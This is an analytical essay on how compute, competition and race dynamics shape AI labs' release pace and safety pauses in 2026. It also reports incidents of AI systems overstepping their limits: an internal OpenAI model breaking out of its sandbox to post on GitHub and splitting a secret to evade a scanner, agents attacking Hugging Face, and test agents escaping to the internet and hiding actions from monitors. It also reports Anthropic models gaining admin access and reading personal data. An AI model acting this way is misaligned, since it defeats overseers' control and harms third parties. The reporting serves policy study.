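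A compute shortage could therefore lead a lab to release expensive models early but narrowly, and efficient models early and widely. More compute would not make the lab release either kind sooner.

Labs are under less pressure to release early when investors will pay for chips. Anthropic's share sale raised more than its compute commitments for the next year, so at the end of 2026 the company doesn't have to launch a particular model early to buy compute. A small lab with little cash would find it much harder to wait.

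### The case for releasing early and often

OpenAI has long argued that releasing models early is good for safety. It calls its approach iterative deployment, which means releasing them in steps and using what it learns from each to make the next safer.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes how the company released two of its early language models, GPT-3 and InstructGPT, in stages. OpenAI first gave them to a small number of users in private tests. It tried riskier uses with a few customers, limited how much people could use the models, and reviewed what went wrong before giving more people access. It ended the waiting list for its API only once it was more confident that it could detect misuse.

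OpenAI learned things from people's use of GPT-3 that it might not have learned in a laboratory. It had worried about political disinformation, but it also found people using the model to advertise dubious medical products and to act out racist fantasies. It also found that its limit on how much text the model could write at once did little to reduce violations.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued more broadly that people and governments need time to adapt to AI, and that a gradual transition is better than a sudden one. OpenAI uses "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that is generally smarter than humans. The company said it would change its plans significantly if the harms of releasing models, such as "accelerating an unsafe race", came to outweigh the benefits.

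OpenAI also argued, in a passage included in the Alignment Forum's copy of the essay, *Sam Altman*, that developing AI earlier would make progress slower at the most dangerous stage. If AI research starts late, the world will already have a large stock of chips, and a new discovery could lead to a very sudden jump in ability. OpenAI thought that starting earlier would leave less of this unused potential, which is called a compute overhang.

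By 2025 OpenAI had put its view more strongly, writing in *How we think about safety and alignment* that if AI improves in small steps, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It attributed its 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2, an early language model, to an older view that AGI would arrive in one sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, disagreed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he said that OpenAI was already practising iterative deployment when it released GPT-2 gradually. If he is right, iterative deployment supports holding a model back as much as releasing it.

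The best recent evidence for the doctrine comes from a model OpenAI released to its own staff. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model, which was designed to work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI told it to post some results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent about an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to keep it off the internet, and posted the results on GitHub. In another case, it split a password-like code in two so that a security scanner would not recognise it.

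OpenAI's usual tests had missed this kind of behaviour. The company paused access, used the incidents to write new tests, and added a monitor that looks at the whole session instead of one action at a time. It then gave staff limited access again. OpenAI learned this from use by only a small group of closely watched users, so the example supports starting small much more than releasing to the public quickly. Even with so few users, OpenAI couldn't entirely undo the mistake, because other people working on the benchmark had copied the model's method before the company withdrew the post.

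### Objections to iterative deployment

Scott Alexander made the main objection in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). If OpenAI really wanted society to adapt gradually, he argued, it would release one model, wait until people had adapted and researchers had learned what they could, and only then release the next. Instead, it released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February 2023 and was about to announce GPT-4. He thought nobody had adapted to any of them.

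The objection is at least as strong now. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 in September. Studying how a model affects schools or jobs takes longer than the few months between these releases, and passing a law about it takes longer still.

Alexander also argued that even harmless chatbots leave safety researchers less time to prepare for dangerous systems, because they attract money and competitors, which makes AI improve faster. He considered several replies OpenAI might make, including that a careful lab should build up a lead now and slow down later, when there are more dangerous models to study. He doubted this would work, because competitors had caught up with OpenAI within months. Leads have been about as short in 2026.

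Another possible reply is that if researchers find the easy improvements now, later progress will depend on buying more chips, and Alexander wrote that compute "grows slowly and conspicuously". Its growth is still conspicuous but no longer slow. OpenAI's own fleet grew about 17-fold in the two years to December 2025. Buying chips that fast makes a later jump in ability easier, which undermines OpenAI's argument about compute overhang.

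OpenAI can reasonably answer the first objection by pointing out that if it waited for society to adapt, its competitors might not, and people would face the same new abilities from another company. Competition makes it hard for OpenAI to slow down by itself, but that doesn't show the current pace is safe.

OpenAI also has commercial reasons to favor iterative deployment. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* (2026) describes the principles in Altman's April essay as also justifying the company's business decisions. In that essay, Altman calls iterative deployment one of the most important things OpenAI has figured out, and says that society must understand and adapt to each new level of AI. The commercial benefit doesn't make his argument wrong, but it raises the question of what OpenAI would do if iterative deployment conflicted with its business interests.

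OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before it goes to outside users. OpenAI acknowledges that these new requirements slow its releases. It adopted them after the Hugging Face incident in July showed that it couldn't rely on sandboxes alone. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. It also said that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

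The current doctrine is closer to the 2022 version than to the 2025 slogan, because it gives small groups access first and widens access later. It still has no rule for how long each step should last. That mattered less in 2022, when OpenAI had few chips and had to let people in slowly anyway. The company now has enough chips to go from paying subscribers to a billion people in a day.

### The releases of 2026

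If more compute made labs release sooner, the labs with the most chips should have released models more often. The table compares their compute at the end of 2025, using Epoch AI's median estimates, with launches between April and November 10, 2026:

| Lab | Compute (million H100e) | Launches |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | GPT-5.5 (April); GPT-5.6 (July); GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol (September); GPT-6.1 Terra (October) |
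| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | Not counted |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 (April); Opus 4.8 (May); Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Sonnet 5 (June); Opus 5 (July); Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 (September); Haiku 5.5 (October); Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (November) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | Muse Spark (April); list incomplete |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | Grok 4.7 (September); list incomplete |

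Only OpenAI and Anthropic have release lists complete enough to compare. Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI but released more often. It made 11 releases and OpenAI made at least six, counting models launched together as one release. Most of Anthropic's dates come from Willison, and the date of GPT-6.1 Terra comes from OpenAI's *Recent news*.

That is only weak evidence against a simple link between compute and speed, because the comparison depends heavily on what counts as a release. Anthropic may divide its improvements into more versions, and Mythos Preview went to only about 50 organizations at first. The table omits OpenAI's October rollout of GPT-6 in ChatGPT because the models weren't new, yet that rollout probably reached more people than all of Anthropic's launches combined.

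Even complete lists for all five labs couldn't show what caused the difference. With only five labs, the correlation between compute and releases would have to be above about 0.88 (where 1 is a perfect match) to be statistically significant by the usual test. The labs also differ in their customers, money and attitude to risk, and any of these could affect both how much compute they buy and how often they release. Releases can also affect compute, since a successful launch brings in money for chips. The December 2025 figures were also soon out of date, since Anthropic was renting a large new site by May.

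A better test is whether a lab speeds up when it gets more chips. Anthropic had four launches between the start of 2026 and its SpaceX deal on May 6, about one every 31 days. From then until November 10 it had nine, about one every 21 days. This speedup would be expected if a lack of compute had been slowing its launches.

However, even if launches came at random at the same average rate all year, there would be about a 35% chance of so few of the 13 falling before the deal. Anthropic also went from merging about 2,500 code changes a day in May to more than 30,000 in September, according to Willison, with Claude writing most of the code. Faster software development could explain more frequent releases, and the new chips may have helped speed up that development too.

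The most useful figure would be the time between the end of a model's training and its release. If that time shrank whenever a lab got more chips, and the safety tests stayed the same, compute would be a likely cause. OpenAI published the month GPT-4 finished training, but labs seldom give such dates, so outsiders can't make this comparison for 2026 models.

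## Does being ahead make a lab more careful or less?

In theory, being ahead should make a lab more careful, because a lab well ahead of its rivals can use part of its lead for safety work and still finish first. This works only if the lead is long compared with the delay from precautions, and the leads of 2026 were short. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped training that year because of security problems, and neither claimed that a comfortable lead had allowed it to stop.

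### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race as a contest between teams that can give up safety for speed. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

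A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If another team succeeds, the losers get 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, where s is the leader's level, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore stays behind if:

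s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which is the same as s ≤ Δ ÷ e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ ÷ e, or complete safety if Δ is at least e.

The model has no months in it, but it is easy to add them. If complete safety takes 10 months, a lead of 2 months is a Δ of 0.2. With e at 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25, which leaves a 75% chance of disaster. If it tried 0.5 instead, the follower could win with a level just under 0.3. That is worth more to the follower than the 0.1 it would get by losing, so it would overtake. Longer leads and lower enmity both help:

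| Lead | Leader's safety if e = 0.8 | Leader's safety if e = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 4 months | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 months | 0.75 | 1 |
| 8 months | 1 | 1 |

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but only the follower's affects this calculation. The leader always prefers to win, because at any given speed it can be safer than the follower by Δ. So a leader that hardly minds losing still has to take fewer safety precautions if its rival minds losing a lot.

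The model's oddest result is that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. The paper draws each team's capability at random between 0 and µ, and a high µ means that skill matters more than skipping precautions. With µ at 2, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 0% | 60% |
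| Only their own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Teams that can see they are neck and neck both cut their precautions. A team that knows nothing can't tell whether cutting them would make the difference, so it has less reason to do it. (With a low µ and low enmity, the order of the last two rows can reverse.)

### Later models

*To regulate or not* (2019) models the race as many rounds of development. Safe teams spend resources on precautions and move one step per round, while unsafe teams skip them and move faster. If unsafe teams move 1.25 steps per round, a safe team with a 5-step lead will beat an unsafe one that has 20 steps to go, but not one that has 50 to go. The same lead can therefore be enough to protect a careful team near the end of a race but too small near the start. The model assumes that an accident hurts only the careless team, so it fits a security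 breach that gets one lab's product suspended better than it fits a global catastrophe.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race that could end in a disaster that hurts everyone. The players keep racing however large the disaster would be.

A simple example shows how that can happen. Suppose a lab gains 10 by launching first, and any launch has a 10% chance of a disaster in which every lab loses D. The lab expects 10 − 0.1D if it launches, and −0.1D if it waits and a rival launches. Launching is better by 10, however large D is. The size of the disaster matters only if waiting might prevent it. With a long lead, waiting can prevent it, because no rival is able to launch for a while.

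*Racing to Ruin* (2026) includes a footnote with a formula that can be used to weigh the value of delay. The value of a launch is π ÷ (r + λ). On the usual reading, π is the yearly profit, r is the discount rate and λ is the yearly risk of a disaster that ends the profit. Suppose r and λ are both 10%, and a month of extra testing lowers λ to 9%. The launch is then worth about 5% more, before counting any profit lost to the delay. A lab with a long lead that loses 2% of its profit by waiting a month makes more money by running the test, while a lab with a close rival that loses 10% makes more by skipping it, although the danger is the same.

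Other writers dispute that racing is worthwhile at all. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people who favour a race neglect its risks, may overestimate the prize, and forget that racing makes opponents race too. These people often see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but counting the risks can change that. Suppose two rivals each get 3 if both hold back, and one that races alone gets 4. If the extra danger lowers the racer's result by 2, racing alone is worth only 2, and neither has a reason to start. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

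### How well do these models describe AI labs?

So far, the labs aren't competing for a single prize. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 even though Anthropic took in more, so coming second is far from a disaster. This suggests that enmity is well below 1, in which case the model predicts more safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) considers lowering enmity further through an agreement to share very large profits. But if AI soon speeds up AI research a great deal, the first lab to reach that point might keep its lead permanently. A lab that believes this has far more reason to cut corners.

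Labs know a fair amount about each other. They can test a rival's released models, but OpenAI had to guess Anthropic's power capacity. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams were close to the safest case in their model, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. Labs now have a much better idea of both, which, according to the model, makes the race more dangerous.

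The most important assumption here is that a lead in compute means a lead in capability. OpenAI had about one and a half times Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025, yet many insiders thought Anthropic had the better models in the months that followed. A lab can't use a compute lead to test its model for extra months if its rival's model is just as good.

Extra chips can still improve safety by letting a lab run its tests faster. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) connects the price of compute to the "safety tax", the extra cost of making an AI system safe. If faster tests cut the time needed for complete safety from 10 months to 5, a 2-month lead would give a Δ of 0.4 instead of 0.2, and in the example with e at 0.8 the leader's safety would double to 0.5. The extra compute would make the lab more careful without making its models any better. More chips can't speed up everything,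 though. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders first, they needed time to repair their software, and Anthropic's chips couldn't do most of that work.

### Anthropic's promise to pause, if it is ahead

Anthropic has put a version of the race model's logic into its rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

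Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* accepts this as a serious argument. It also lists what replaced Anthropic's promise: a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, regular risk reports, outside review in some cases, and recommendations for the whole industry.

Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes the old promise as the only brake in the policy and objects that Anthropic will now grade itself against goals it wrote. Investors valued Anthropic at around $4 billion when it made the promise and at $380 billion in the month it withdrew the promise, so keeping it had become far more expensive.

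The clause's timing is a smaller problem than its effect if every lab adopted it. Two closely matched labs could then both continue with inadequate safeguards, in the situation where the race model predicts the least safety. Anthropic also has to judge for itself whether its lead is significant. In spring 2026 it could have cited its coding models as evidence of a significant lead, or OpenAI's larger computing fleet as evidence against one. And the clause gives a safety-minded lab a reason to race for a lead, so that it is in a position to stop later.

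Anthropic can fairly answer that a promise it would break under pressure protects nobody, and that if it stops alone, a less careful company may take its place. The LessWrong forum post *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* counters that the usual case against a unilateral pause leaves out how the pause would affect everyone else, and mentions that Mythos seems to have been a wake-up call. A pause by a leading lab would certainly get attention, but it would be very expensive, and competitors might not follow.

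### The pauses of 2026

In practice both labs stopped some of their work in 2026, including Anthropic, whose policy no longer promised it.

| What stopped | When | Stated reason | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, announced August 18 | Agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Astra might be dangerously good at hacking | OpenAI resumed training and began releasing Astra on September 3 |
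| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | To check behaviour and safeguards in smaller runs first | OpenAI went ahead |
| Anthropic: some cyber tests and higher-risk training environments | Summer | Models had entered outside computer systems during tests | The pause in training environments lasted several weeks |
| Anthropic: pre-training of a new frontier model | More than a month; dates not public | To protect the model from theft | Delayed, not cancelled |
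| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | A research model had reached the internet | OpenAI resumed after repairs |
| OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | The model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope | Not among OpenAI's launches up to November 10 |

OpenAI's August pauses followed an incident in July, when agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said it had slowed down to meet its standards for monitoring, alignment and security, which "must stay ahead" of the risks of developing such models. It spent the two weeks attacking its own research environments to find weak points, and improved its monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that smaller training runs continued while the largest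 one waited. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* that it restarted that run on August 28, though some news reports still described it as on hold in mid-September.

In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. During the pause that followed, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws they had used and gave the fairly modest assurance that it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

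The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, so the pause made other companies' software safer too.

OpenAI decided for itself when it was ready to resume frontier AI training. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organizations it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

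OpenAI gave up more when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). OpenAI still released two other models of the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol in September and GPT-6.1 Terra in October, so it kept part of the revenue.

Anthropic's problems began when an outside partner's testing environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. Four Anthropic models got into real computer systems in sessions that lasted 10 to 34 hours. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that one of them found a stored password, gained administrator access and read someone's personal data. Anthropic found no sign that the models had tried to avoid human oversight.

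Anthropic delayed its new frontier model for a different reason. It wanted better protection against theft of the model's weights, the parameters that anyone would need to run a copy. This is partly a safety measure, but Anthropic also mentioned its intellectual property, and any company would want to protect a product that costs billions of dollars to make.

### Did the lab with more compute wait longer?

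There is little sign that being ahead makes a lab more or less careful. OpenAI stopped some or all of its most advanced reinforcement learning for about 25 days in total. Anthropic delayed one pre-training run by more than a month and paused some training environments for several weeks. OpenAI's September halt covered more of its work than Anthropic's pauses did, and OpenAI also gave up a release. But OpenAI had more to fix, since its agents had attacked another company in July and one of its models had escaped again in September.

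OpenAI's 25 days of pauses were only about a quarter as long as its lead in compute over Anthropic, which was about 100 days in December 2025.

Both labs paused after something went wrong or to guard against a particular threat, and the pauses known to have ended did so once the lab thought it had dealt with the problem. Neither lab publicly made a pause depend on what a rival was doing. This is encouraging because it suggests that a lab will pause for a few weeks even in close competition. It isn't evidence that a lab would pause for a year, which would put it far behind its rivals.

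Anthropic warns in its prospectus that even short pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. It also admits that its precautions may make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals that don't limit themselves in the same way, as Yeni Şafak reports.

### Amodei's proposal to slow down together

If each lab is afraid to stop alone, they could agree to slow down together. Amodei (2026) proposed this on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wants to slow the growth of AI's capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, he says he was convinced by early signs of self-improving AI and the attack on Hugging Face.

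His plan, as Alberto describes it in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, has three stages. AI companies would first let independent evaluators work inside them. Labs in the United States and other democracies would then coordinate their pace, followed later by some international coordination that included China.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic committed only to the evaluators and still maintains in its prospectus that the rest must cover the whole industry. That is consistent with the lead clause, since Anthropic would slow down only if it could do so without losing its position.

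Altman agreed with Amodei the same day and promised that OpenAI would let in evaluators too. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also supported a slower pace. But the labs disagreed on how to start. Amodei wanted a waiver from antitrust law, which can forbid competitors from coordinating, while Altman saw no need to wait for one before starting the safety work.

Governments were the bigger obstacle. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Xi Jinping called the idea a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto, and China's state-run Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to keep China down and preserve an American monopoly. Alberto concluded that a slowdown probably wasn't going to happen.

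Critics in the United States, including David Sacks, an investor who had advised the White House on AI, questioned Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine. But Anthropic was winning the race and about to sell shares, and Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed the evaluators but said that a handful of companies must not control AI.

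Karpf is right that the company in front has an interest in everyone else slowing down. Whether a slowdown would keep Anthropic in front depends partly on compute, because chips would keep arriving during the slowdown.

### What would a halt do to a compute lead?

Neither Amodei's supporters nor his critics seem to have published an answer, so this one is an inference from the labs' known contracts and spending. Halting training wouldn't stop chip deliveries or the bills for them. CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* notes that Anthropic must make many of its payments regardless of how much capacity it uses.

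Suppose two labs agree to stop training for six months:

| Million H100e | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at the start | 2 | 1 |
| Of these, used for training and research | 1 | 0.5 |
| Chips that arrive during the halt | 1 | 1.5 |
| Chips at the end | 3 | 2.5 |
| Available for training and research afterwards, if each serves customers as before | 2 | 2 |

Lab A starts the halt with twice as much training compute as Lab B, and by the end the two have the same amount. A would have lost its lead without the halt too, because the chips would still have arrived, but the halt prevents A from using that lead while it lasts. A halt therefore hurts a lab that is ahead in compute now and helps one that has more chips on order. It also helps whichever lab has the best model when training stops, because nobody can release a better one.

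A halt in autumn 2026 would probably have suited Anthropic. It had higher revenue than OpenAI and models that were at least competitive, while OpenAI's lead in compute was shrinking. So Karpf's suspicion has some basis, even if Amodei never made this calculation. A halt in 2027 might favour OpenAI instead, if OpenAI is right that it will have more than 10 GW that year and Anthropic only 7 or 8.

Both labs could also use their idle training chips to serve customers. Going by Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, moving half of its training, research and internal compute to paying customers would more than double the compute they get. OpenAI split its 2025 spending about evenly between those uses and serving users, so the same move would give its users about 50% more. Anthropic also had more customers waiting than OpenAI did. Not all training chips are suitable for serving, and so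 much new supply would lower prices, but the extra sales would help pay for the contracts.

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models less than six months old, because customers switch when something better appears. The main commercial difference between stopping together and stopping alone is therefore whether a competitor releases a better model. The old models would keep selling if every lab stopped, but if Anthropic stopped alone, OpenAI would soon have a better model, and Anthropic would be trying to sell more of its old ones as demand for them fell.

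When the halt ended, the labs would have far more chips for training than before. Lab A could double its training and research compute at once, and Lab B could quadruple it. They might also have better methods by then, if the agreement stopped only large training runs and let them continue small experiments, as OpenAI did in August. Six months of slower progress could end in a sudden jump. An agreement could prevent that by limiting how fast the largest training runs may grow after the restart, but the labs would then have to accept using many of their new chips only to serve customers or run safety tests.

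Such a limit would be hard to check from outside, because the same chips can often both serve customers and train models. Embedded evaluators could look at what the chips were running, so Amodei's plan sensibly starts with them.

An agreement to halt training wouldn't bind companies that hadn't signed it. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to endanger the Western lead. Yet in the first half of 2026, the best open-weight models, several of them Chinese, trailed the best closed ones by only about four months. If their developers kept training at the same pace through a six-month halt, they would catch up before it ended.
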